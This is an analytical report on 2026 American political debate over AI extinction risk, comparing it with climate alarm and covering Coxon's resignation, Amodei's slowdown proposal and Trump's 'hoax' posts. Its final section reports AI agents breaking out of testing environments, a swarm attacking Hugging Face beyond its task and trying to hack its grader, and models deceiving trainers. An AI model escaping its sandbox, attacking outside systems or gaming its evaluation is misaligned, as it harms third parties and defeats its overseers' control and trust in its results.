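Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, replied to Sacks that month that people on both the right and the left see serious risks in AI. The letter that Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed in May supports his point. His reply is a good answer to the claim that the fear is a left-wing cause, but a weaker one to the charge of panic, because people in both parties could be panicking.

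The fullest American version also appeared in June, in the online newsletter The Dossier. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* describes a routine in which activists predict a catastrophe, demand sweeping government action and then, when the date passes, set a new one and repeat the demand.

### Covid and the millennium bug

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Conservative writers drew more comparisons with earlier alarms. Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up*, suggested that someone had planned the alarm in advance. He pointed out that the Wall Street Journal had an exclusive story ready before Coxon's post and that Democrats in Congress had already written their bills.

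Strom admits he has no direct proof, and his circumstantial evidence is weak. People who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper first, and Sanders had been introducing bills on AI since March.

The three comparisons in his title also make different points. The millennium bug, or Y2K, is supposed to be an example of a danger that was never real. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so people feared that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900 and that power stations and banks would fail. The Critic's *AI is the end nigh*, a 2023 column, argues that countries that spent nothing on repairs did about as well as those that spent millions.

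This is a better argument than a list of failed predictions, because it compares places that took precautions with places that didn't. It is still not conclusive, since the countries that spent little may have relied less on old computers or used software that others had already fixed. Nobody could make the same comparison for a loss of control over AI, because an AI that escaped in one country would also endanger countries that had taken precautions.

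People who bring up Covid mostly mean that experts and governments overreacted or abused their authority, not that the danger was imaginary, since Covid killed millions of people. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) warns against rushed regulation and argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI. In his view, AI is a tool with many uses, and medicine, commerce and defence each need their own rules. He quotes Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under Biden, as saying that AI companies are not exempt from existing laws.

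Lind's approach suits fraud or a defective product, where a court can punish the company and compensate the victim afterwards. It does little about a harm so large that no company could pay for it. Khan herself wanted to enforce existing laws alongside any new efforts.

### Whether the same people give both warnings

The claim that AI alarm has replaced climate alarm combines four claims: that the same people give both warnings, that alarm about AI grew as alarm about the climate faded, that both alarms exist to justify state control or jobs for experts, and that this prediction of doom will fail because earlier ones did. Each could be true without the others, and only the last has much bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

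Young describes new people warning about AI to the same audience that climate warnings had, while the Dossier argues that the people who warned about climate change are now warning about AI. Trump later made the same argument as the Dossier.

The Dossier has some real examples. Bill McKibben, who in 1989 wrote one of the first popular books on global warming, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. He said that the world's failure to heed early warnings about the climate was a reason to think this one through. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets the Doomsday Clock, which represents how close its experts think humanity is to catastrophe. In January 2026 it moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, and listed AI as a threat along with nuclear war and climate change.

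Another example is David Sirota, who co-wrote the story of the climate satire *Don't Look Up* and once wrote speeches for Sanders. Shapira asked him about superintelligence in *I Challenged DON’T LOOK UP’s Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*. Sirota agreed that it should be "front of mind" but said he was ultimately not a doomer.

None of these people gave up one cause for another. McKibben added AI to his existing concerns, as did the Bulletin, which began with a focus on nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Young's example of a climate campaigner who moved on is Greta Thunberg, who took up the Palestinian cause rather than AI.

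Climate activists like McKibben are also a small minority of those who warn about AI. Neither Hinton nor Yudkowsky has been a leading voice on the climate. Bengio comes closer because he co-wrote a 2019 paper on climate change, but it was about how machine learning could help cut emissions. Musk, who made a fortune from electric cars, has worried about both climate change and AI, but he also endorsed Trump.

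In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) writes that fears about the climate and about AI have captured "two almost completely distinct groups" of scientifically educated people, who rarely talk to each other. He suspects that people in many societies associate the climate movement with the centre-left and fear of AI with right-wing libertarians, though he doubts that this is settled. He offers no survey to support this, but his view shows how differently informed observers can place the same groups.

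Two articles from September fit Schliesser's impression better than Trump's. The conservative Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) complained that newspapers had filled their pages with heatwaves and 156 articles on hosepipe bans while barely noticing that a Russian drone had chosen its own target in Ukraine and killed three civilians. Twelve days later, the socialist magazine Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) dismissed talk of extinction as a fantasy that distracts people from the damage AI is already doing.

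Polling offers a rough test of the claim among voters. In March 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of Republicans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centres. In the same month, only 6 per cent of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change. Even if that 6 per cent all worried a great deal about data centres too, more than three quarters of the Republicans with that worry did not worry a great deal about climate change. The data-centre question was about the environment, not extinction, but it is still relevant because Trump's version of the claim includes people who object to data centres.

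The "same people" argument, which uses a person's views on the climate to discredit their warnings about AI, can also be used to discredit sceptics' reassurances. The New World's *AI isn’t a threat, says noted science expert Toby Young* mocked Young for telling readers not to worry about AI, "just like climate change".

### Whether one alarm rose as the other fell

Young is right that the news has been covering climate change less. The Media and Climate Change Observatory, based at the University of Colorado, counts stories in 131 newspapers and broadcasters in 59 countries. Coverage fell 14 per cent in 2025, the third-warmest year on record, according to CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026). Covering Climate Now's *Announcing ‘A Burning House, A Quiet Media, A Silenced Majority’* (2026) reports that the American networks ABC, CBS and NBC cut their climate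 airtime by 35 per cent that year. The decline then steepened, with 25 per cent less coverage in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to the Observatory's *Windfall war profits* (2026).

*AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026) found that from January 2025 to June 2026, about 10 per cent of stories in more than 1,600 English-language news outlets mentioned AI and about 2 per cent mentioned climate change.

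The timing does not fit the theory, however. ReportEarth's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (2025) shows that coverage in the leading American newspapers peaked in late 2021, around the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, and then declined. ChatGPT appeared a year later. Living on Earth's *Climate Coverage Dropoff* reports that worldwide coverage has fallen by nearly 40 per cent since 2021.

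Max Boykoff, who leads the observatory, attributes the 2025 decline to shrinking newsrooms, tired readers, journalists' caution about a politicised subject, and a Trump administration that produces more news than anyone can cover. He does not mention AI, but he says that stories compete for limited space, so AI may well have taken some of it. The size of the decline is also uncertain. The observatory searches mainly for "climate change" and "global warming", so it can miss an article about Britain's net zero policy that uses neither phrase. It also does not adjust for newspapers publishing fewer articles overall.

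Simon found that only about 0.05 per cent of stories mentioned both climate and AI, though many presumably would if journalists were moving their audience from one alarm to the other. If the two subjects were unrelated, about 0.2 per cent of stories would mention both by chance (10 per cent of 2 per cent), four times as many as Simon found.

News coverage is also a poor measure of alarm. A story about Nvidia's share price counts as AI coverage, and climate coverage fell while public concern did not. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that 44 per cent of American adults worried a great deal about the climate in March 2026, close to the record of 46 per cent in 2020 and far above the 25 per cent of 2011.

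Another critic of doomers dates their fear much earlier than Young does. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) quotes Sankar, the technology chief of a large defence software company, as saying that effective altruism is a "doomsday cult" that has predicted the end of humanity since the early 2000s. He is roughly right about the date, though the name "effective altruism" came later. The fear therefore existed before *An Inconvenient Truth* and cannot have begun as a replacement for it.

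### Whether both alarms serve the same interests

People who warn about AI and people who warn about the climate often ask for similar things, including regulation and international agreements. The Dossier takes this as a sign that the threat hardly matters and control is the real aim. But any threat believed to cross borders will prompt calls for agreements between governments, so those calls don't show whether the threat is real. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons, and few people think the nuclear threat was a pretext for control.

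Young's point about jobs has some force, since a new regulator would hire people who understand AI, and those people have a reason to want one. But the experts with the most to gain from AI are the researchers who build it. The strictest proposals, such as the worldwide halt Yudkowsky wants, would put many of them out of work, so job creation is an unlikely motive for those proposals. Alarm can also support less government as well as more. Sacks, for example, argued against public ownership by forecasting an Orwellian state AI.

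Young believes that no regulation is necessary because a rogue chatbot's escape would destroy the company's business, which gives the company its own reason to be careful. But the most a company can lose is what it owns, while an accident may cost other people far more, so the company has too little reason to prevent it. Young jokes that critics treat Palantir as the new Union Carbide. That chemical company also had strong commercial reasons to prevent a gas leak, yet its Indian subsidiary's plant leaked gas over the city of Bhopal in 1984 and killed thousands.

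### What failed predictions can tell us

Only the argument from past failed warnings bears on whether AI is dangerous. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) compared Coxon's warning to two older ones. In 1970 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the next ten years. In 2018 Thunberg passed on a warning that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years.

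Ehrlich's prediction was clear, had a date and was badly wrong. Thunberg's is harder to score because it set a deadline for giving up fossil fuels but no date for the extinction. The missing date makes it a poor prediction, but people still being alive does not show that it failed.

Past failures count against a new prediction if the same person or method produced both. Ehrlich's record is a good reason to doubt his next book, but it gives very little reason to doubt Coxon, who uses different evidence to answer a different question.

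The best version of the argument is therefore that the two alarms share a method. Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher who teaches a seminar on forecasting, makes this case in *The Doom Franchise* (2026). He compares today's AI forecasts with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that used a computer simulation to predict environmental collapse. In both cases, he argues, charts and numbers give an extrapolated curve an illusion of objectivity. Any quantity that keeps doubling will soon become enormous, so the forecast depends on whether the doubling continues. This is a good reason to distrust a date for superintelligence based on extrapolation, but it does not affect the argument that machines more capable than people would be hard to control whenever they arrived.

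Independent evidence can outweigh even a poor record. Suppose one in ten alarms of a certain kind has proved right. Without further information, the sensible estimate for a new alarm is 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. Then someone with no stake in the alarm runs a test that comes up positive 20 times as often when the danger is real as when it isn't. A positive result multiplies the odds by 20, giving 20 to 9, or a probability of about 69 per cent. The bad record still counts, because the same result would have raised even odds to about 95 per cent.

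For AI, such evidence would have to come from what the systems do. Young mentions that *Chasing Utopia* includes facts about autonomous drones going rogue and language models trying to deceive their trainers, but complains that horror-film images drown them out. That may be a fair criticism of the film, but he does not discuss the facts themselves, which are what could persuade a sceptic. They fall far short of proving that AI will cause extinction, since a model that deceives its trainers in a test may be easy to catch and correct.

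Nobody would be alive to look back on a correct prediction of literal human extinction, so every past prediction of it that anyone can list must have failed, however large the danger was at the time. A list of past predictions is more informative about famines or oil shortages, because people survive those and can count them.

Some older fears were also partly right. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes how people after the First World War reasoned that weapons would keep getting more destructive and that the next wars would therefore end civilisation. Weapons did get more destructive, but civilisation has so far survived. Schliesser gives a happier example from the eighteenth century, when educated people worried that the solar system was unstable and that planets might collide. Mathematicians worked on the problem and found that the orbits were more stable than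 people had feared. The fear faded because people investigated it, not because they were reminded of earlier doomsdays.

The record of climate predictions partly supports the sceptics. Gore's date for the Arctic was wrong, and much earlier than most scientists expected. But the mainstream prediction that the world would keep warming was right. One lesson might be to ignore activists' dates for the end of the world and listen to scientists' less dramatic forecasts.

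### Lost jobs and extinction as one prediction

Several critics answer warnings about extinction with employment figures. The Dossier says it will test the central claim of AI doom, but it tests whether AI is putting people out of work. It cites Yale's Budget Lab, which found a stable labour market, and March research by Anthropic that found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. Speaking to Kudlow, Sacks cited the May jobs report, which showed about 172,000 new jobs.

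The Yale and Anthropic findings are good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. They are weaker evidence against the forecast that the Dossier attributes to Sanders, that AI could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, because less than a year had passed. Sacks's figure is weaker still. He credited AI with a lot of the increase, but a one-month total cannot show how many jobs AI created or removed.

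None of these numbers measures the chance that people will lose control of a future system. Forecasts of job loss and loss of control are related, since AI that can do almost any job would probably also be harder to control. But software can replace a clerk without threatening anyone's life, and a small number of people could use AI to make a biological weapon while employment is high.

The Dossier also argues that nothing could refute the doomers, because they would take layoffs as proof of the danger and an absence of layoffs as proof that it was merely delayed. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that the data have already refuted them. More interestingly, it suggests that the warnings may be partly self-fulfilling, since managers who expect AI to replace junior programmers may stop hiring them before any machine can do the work. If so, alarm about jobs does some harm even when it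 is wrong, but warnings about extinction have no similar effect.

### How climate change became partisan

The comparison with climate change is more useful as a guide to politics than as evidence about AI. Republican leaders turned against climate policy gradually. In 1988 George H. W. Bush promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". After the fight over the Kyoto treaty in the 1990s, the party's 2008 presidential candidate, John McCain, still wanted to cap emissions. Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker, appeared with Nancy Pelosi that year in a television advertisement calling for action. But in 2009 only eight House Republicans voted for the Democrats' bill to cap emissions.

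Gallup's surveys show the public dividing over the same period.

| Gallup's measure | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame human activity for warming, 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| Blame human activity for warming, 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 points |
| Worry a great deal, average for 2009–2016 | 49% | 15% | 34 points |
| Worry a great deal, average since 2017 | 69% | 11% | 58 points |

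In 2001 a majority of each party accepted that human activity was causing climate change, so the present partisan gap reflects polarisation since then. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 87 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little about climate change. That gap has been at least 51 points since Pew first asked in 2018.

The research on party cues explains the timing fairly well, since Republicans seem to have followed their own leaders and also reacted against Democratic leaders' warnings. Gallup's figures on worry suggest that Democrats can react against Republican leaders too. After 2017, Democrats' level of worry changed by 20 points and Republicans' by 4, and for much of that time a Republican president was dismissing the problem. Record temperatures and new campaigns could also explain the change, so this evidence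 is only suggestive. But if cues worked this way on AI, a president who called the risk a hoax might alarm his opponents at least as much as he reassured his supporters.

### Where AI is like the climate and where it isn't

AI has several of the features that made climate change divisive. The worst harms lie in the future, the remedy would restrict a rich industry, and no country can solve the problem alone. Schliesser adds that no likely discovery would end the fear of either, and that both seem to need a political solution. He is struck that people who worry about AI have studied the climate movement's political failures so little. They talk about aligning machines with human values, but he thinks attempts to agree on those values will run into the same disagreements that have delayed climate action.

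Climatologists can measure global warming, know what causes it and broadly agree about both, but nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, and well-informed researchers give answers from almost zero to almost certain. A Republican who doubts human-caused warming rejects a scientific consensus, while many experts agree with one who doubts that AI will kill everyone. This should make it easier to doubt the danger of AI without becoming hostile to science. Expert disagreement also gives voters more reason to rely on their party.

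The two risks also differ in speed. Warming takes decades, and thermometers record it along the way. Schliesser fears that AI systems that improve themselves could change too fast for anyone to notice a threat in time. If he is right, the parties may not have the twenty years they took to divide over the climate.

Oil companies spent years casting doubt on the harm their product did, whereas several leading AI companies say theirs could be catastrophic. Sceptics on the left and right therefore suspect that the warning is an advertisement, a suspicion they could never have had about oil. The AI industry is also more divided politically than the oil industry, which gave most of its political donations to Republicans.

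Restrictions on AI would also cost most voters less today than restrictions on fossil fuels. A carbon tax raises the price of petrol, while a safety test for the largest AI models would hardly affect households, and a halt to data centres might even keep their electricity bills down. Republican politicians therefore have less to offer voters by opposing such rules, though they can still promise growth and appeal to fear of China.

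Finally, the warnings about AI come from a more varied group. For many Republicans, the best-known voice on the climate was Gore, who had run for president against their candidate. On AI they can hear from Bannon, Hawley and Musk as well as from Sanders. Young cast Gawdat as the new Gore, but Gawdat has never run for office and few American voters know his name. Barack Obama may fit that role better. Strom writes that Obama has been consulting with Anthropic and wants Democrats to make AI their top issue. If Obama becomes the main voice on AI risk, Republicans will again hear the warning from a man they voted against.

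## September to December 2026: the President calls AI risk a hoax

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. In the worst case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not part of their task, and tried to hack the program that graded their performance.

### Coxon's resignation

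On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts earnest. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

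In his thread, he tried to explain why people who fear the technology keep building it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not fully taken in the stakes, while those at Anthropic have, but believe nobody else will act responsibly and so feel they must get there first. He also denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, and said that executives who sound measured in public express fear in private.

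Outsiders can't check private remarks, but some of Coxon's colleagues backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger said Coxon was correct but stressed that current models pose relatively little risk. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called the account "broadly accurate". Their support is good evidence that the fear at Anthropic is sincere, but weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI.

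More senior people had said much the same before, to far smaller audiences. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. One explanation is that Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime and were readier to listen. Another is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right.

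The first politicians to react came from both parties. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell". He told the hosts of The View, a daytime talk show, that he had read the whole thread, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. The thread reminded him of when he asked Elon Musk for the odds that AI would destroy humanity, and Musk answered "10-20%".

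Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. For those few days, one of the best-known Republicans in the Senate sounded much more like Sanders than like David Sacks. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called the thread "exhibit number 739" in the case for passing his side's preferred measure, an AI Kill Switch Bill with backers in both parties. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

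### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei published his answer, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make models more capable, for two reasons (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage, but Amodei thought that a more capable swarm with equally bad motives could be catastrophic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

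His plan has three steps. First, each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

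Amodei also says he did not support a slowdown in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be useful. This is a fairly good answer to people who think he simply found a new sales pitch, since he explains what changed.

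Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also let evaluators in. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal. Musk endorsed it too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public. That is a much weaker promise, because a rule about public releases would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face during a test.

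Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers thought the essay was a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's public share sale, while others thought it did not go nearly far enough. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

### The posts of 14 September

Trump rejected the idea at once. On 13 September, during a trip to Ireland, he described the people who wanted to slow down AI as a negative force. The next day he wrote a string of posts on his social network, Truth Social. In one, he wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". Hindustan Times quotes another in which he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the idea of robots marching into cities was even wilder than the "Global Warming Scam".

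Trump also compared AI risk to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). House Democrats led both impeachments, so the comparison encouraged his supporters to associate the warning with the Democratic Party. He called the people behind the warning revolutionaries for an evil cause and said the public would soon learn they were working for others who did not have America's interests at heart. He offered no evidence for this. The claim that they are the same people who warned about the climate is mostly wrong.

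Some of the posts contain arguments as well as accusations. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. It is a good question, but it conflicts with an argument from his own side, since Sacks had been saying for a year that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit from it. If Trump is right that strong rules would ruin the companies, then their leaders are asking for something against their own interests, which suggests that they mean what they say. Sacks's argument assumes that the rules wouldn't ruin them, so both men could be partly right only if they had different rules in mind.

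Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. As proof, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) notes that the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models and that the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk.

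The President concedes here that AI companies can do harmful things and that the government should sometimes stop them. His disagreement with Amodei is about method. A president who acts case by case can move faster than a regulator and can drop a bad rule overnight. But he can only act on what he knows, and a company might not tell him that its models misbehaved in a test. Amodei's outside evaluators are meant to provide that information.

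Trump's last argument was that China was the only country happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He claimed that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but did not say where Xi had announced it. He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was recording a podcast. Huang put him on speaker, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said, and "The whole thing is a hoax."

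Vice President Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, backed the President. Democrats called on Congress to act, and some people wanted it to cancel its planned recess to do so. A week earlier, Cruz and Sanders had said similar things, but now the country's most senior Republicans shared a position and Democrats had a reason to oppose it. This was the clearest party cue on AI so far. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that Trump repeated it on 21 September, again saying that the warnings came from "the same people".

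### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Officials soon identified the supposed conspiracy as effective altruism. The Pentagon's technology office posted an image with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a deep-rooted ideology that was "pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes this as a deliberate effort by the administration to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

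Effective altruism is an easy target for a Republican administration. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70 per cent leaned left, three quarters were white, more than two thirds were men, and the average age was 32. Some effective altruists have also argued for open borders. But tens of millions of Americans say they worry about AI, and the politics of one small movement is weak evidence of theirs. Forlini reads the campaign as an attempt to discredit that wider anxiety before it turns into law. She adds that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began.

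### The memo and the brief

On 24 September the campaign targeted Amodei personally. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo that presents effective altruism as a cultish fringe and Amodei as one of the people who built it. The memo claims that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. Some effective altruists do campaign for shrimp welfare, on the grounds that shrimp may feel pain and are farmed in enormous numbers. The memo also lists abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, without directly linking any of these to Amodei.

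Accounts of the memo's origin differ. Curi and Caputo of Axios, who obtained a copy, write that a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote it, and that it began circulating inside the White House that week. They do not name the adviser or say who passed it around. Delo's *Velešef Anthropica vendarle na večerji pri Trumpu v Beli hiši*, a Slovenian report, says that Trump's allies spread such material in the White House. A columnist at The American Conservative wrote that the White House itself had circulated the memo. Both relied on Axios, so the Axios account is the safest. An outsider wrote the memo for readers in the White House, and it reached them, but nobody has shown that the White House commissioned or adopted it.

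A second document, easily confused with the first, appeared three days later. Trump had invited Amodei to dinner on 27 September, and that day Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, reported that opponents were sending the White House a brief against Amodei. This one focused on his "deep Democratic ties" and "long record of attacking Trump". It imitated Trump's style of posting, including the word "WRONG!" after Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. Curi reports that it was not an internal White House document and that its origin was unclear.

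The dinner went ahead anyway. It was the first time Trump and Amodei had met alone. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the President. *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump said beforehand he would raise the slowdown, and that his own view was "Let's go and let's win".

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic says Amodei does not identify as an effective altruist but sympathizes with some of the movement's tenets, according to Ya Libnan's *AI's man of the moment* (2026), which reprints an Axios newsletter. His sister Daniela, the company's president, said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

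The memo wrongly calls Amodei a founder of effective altruism. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces the movement to two organisations. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, and in 2009 the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income. But Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law and former roommate, and Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, who included Sam Bankman-Fried.

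The company's denials are therefore accurate but narrow. It rejects a label, much as many people reject "doomer", but this does not change the friendships, early funding and shared ideas. These ties are also less unique to Anthropic than the memo suggests, since Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

The movement also has critics outside Trump's circle. One Democratic donor told Axios that its members' beliefs were crazy and that their claims about AI safety were "also bullshit". The donor, who had invested in an AI company, was not neutral either.

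### The critics' best points

In a Fox News interview in mid-September, Shyam Sankar of Palantir called effective altruism a "doomsday cult." Townhall (2026) quotes him as saying in the same interview that Americans should not imagine "brilliant technologists" foreseeing immense risks, because a secular religion has taken over the researchers' minds.

Without the insults, this is a good argument about selection. Many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they already thought AI might destroy humanity. Suppose computer scientists were evenly split on the danger, and only the worried half applied for jobs in AI safety. Every safety researcher would then be worried, and a journalist who interviewed them would get a very misleading picture of what computer scientists think. Coxon's claim that the people building AI fear it, and his colleagues' agreement,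 are weaker evidence if those people joined because they were already afraid.

Selection can also work in the other direction, because people who think the work is too dangerous may refuse to do it or, like Coxon, leave. Nor does selection explain why people such as Geoffrey Hinton became alarmed after decades of building neural networks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so regardless of what their makers believed. Sankar's company sells AI software, which gives him a reason to prefer the other vision he described, of AI as a practical tool for American prosperity.

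Sankar thinks the effective altruists' real obsession is creating a "machine god". If researchers at the leading companies are trying to do that, outsiders have more reason to watch them closely, even if the researchers fear the result for bad reasons.

The critics have a stronger argument about China. Sacks had already objected that China would not follow American safety rules, and the last step of Amodei's plan needs Chinese cooperation. The Global Times' reaction was not promising. Amodei acknowledges that an agreement would be hard to verify, and says that American companies could gain time by coordinating, without giving up the country's lead. That depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are. Alberto thinks they are too far behind for the plan to put the Western lead at risk, but a slowdown would have to end before they caught up.

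Townhall's column argues that existing law can deal with many of AI's harms, the same argument Lind made when he compared the alarm with Covid. That is not very reassuring about the Hugging Face attack, because no person had decided to attack anyone and no law could deter the AI agents that did.

### The argument that talk of doom encourages violence

Another objection to doomers is that their warnings might lead listeners to violence. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, by Abrams (2026), a researcher at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and more extreme actions because ordinary moral rules seem to matter less.

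Her main example is from April 2026, when a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. The suspect had earlier told a podcast's makers that AI would probably end the human race, and Abrams describes a manifesto that listed AI executives to kill. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths. Its leader came from the rationalist community, an online movement in which worry about AI is common, and later favoured violence to stop AI, though Abrams says this person did not represent the community. Her older example is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who sent bombs for nearly 20 years because he thought industrial society was heading for disaster.

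These cases show that a belief in catastrophe can be part of a violent person's reasons, but not how often it leads to violence or whether milder language would have prevented any of it. Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and very few have attacked anybody. Kaczynski turned to violence without any warnings about AI. Abrams also compares the rhetoric to that of Islamic State and white supremacists, but those groups tell their followers to kill, while the best-known people who warn about AI ask for laws and treaties.

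She wants companies to be open about risks, describe them soberly and back their words with careful development. Her advice is mainly for industry leaders, including Altman, Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, who is not a doomer in the usual sense but has lectured on Armageddon and a technology-hating Antichrist.

On the right, the same argument became an attack on a movement. *The doomer delusion*, a May column in The Blaze, said doomers will end up calling for airstrikes on data centres, and likened this to a petrol bomb through Altman's window "but for American AI". Yudkowsky had proposed airstrikes only as a way for states to enforce a treaty, which is quite different from a man attacking a house. Still, someone who says in public that a company is about to kill every child on Earth should expect a few listeners to take the claim as permission for violence, and has good reason to condemn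 violence at the same time.

### Who was behind the backlash

Sacks had accused rich donors of manufacturing fear of AI. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published on 25 September, Johnston (2026) asked instead who was promoting attacks on people who warn about AI.

Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts pushing the story. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is connected to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Another targeted METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which Amodei had suggested as an outside evaluator. All nine had been around for a long time, and all rose sharply after Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay.

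Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the government. Johnston names the White House, the All-In podcast, the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and Andreessen's firm a16z, which pays for some of this advocacy. But he also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, and by a few on the left who regard talk of danger as hype.

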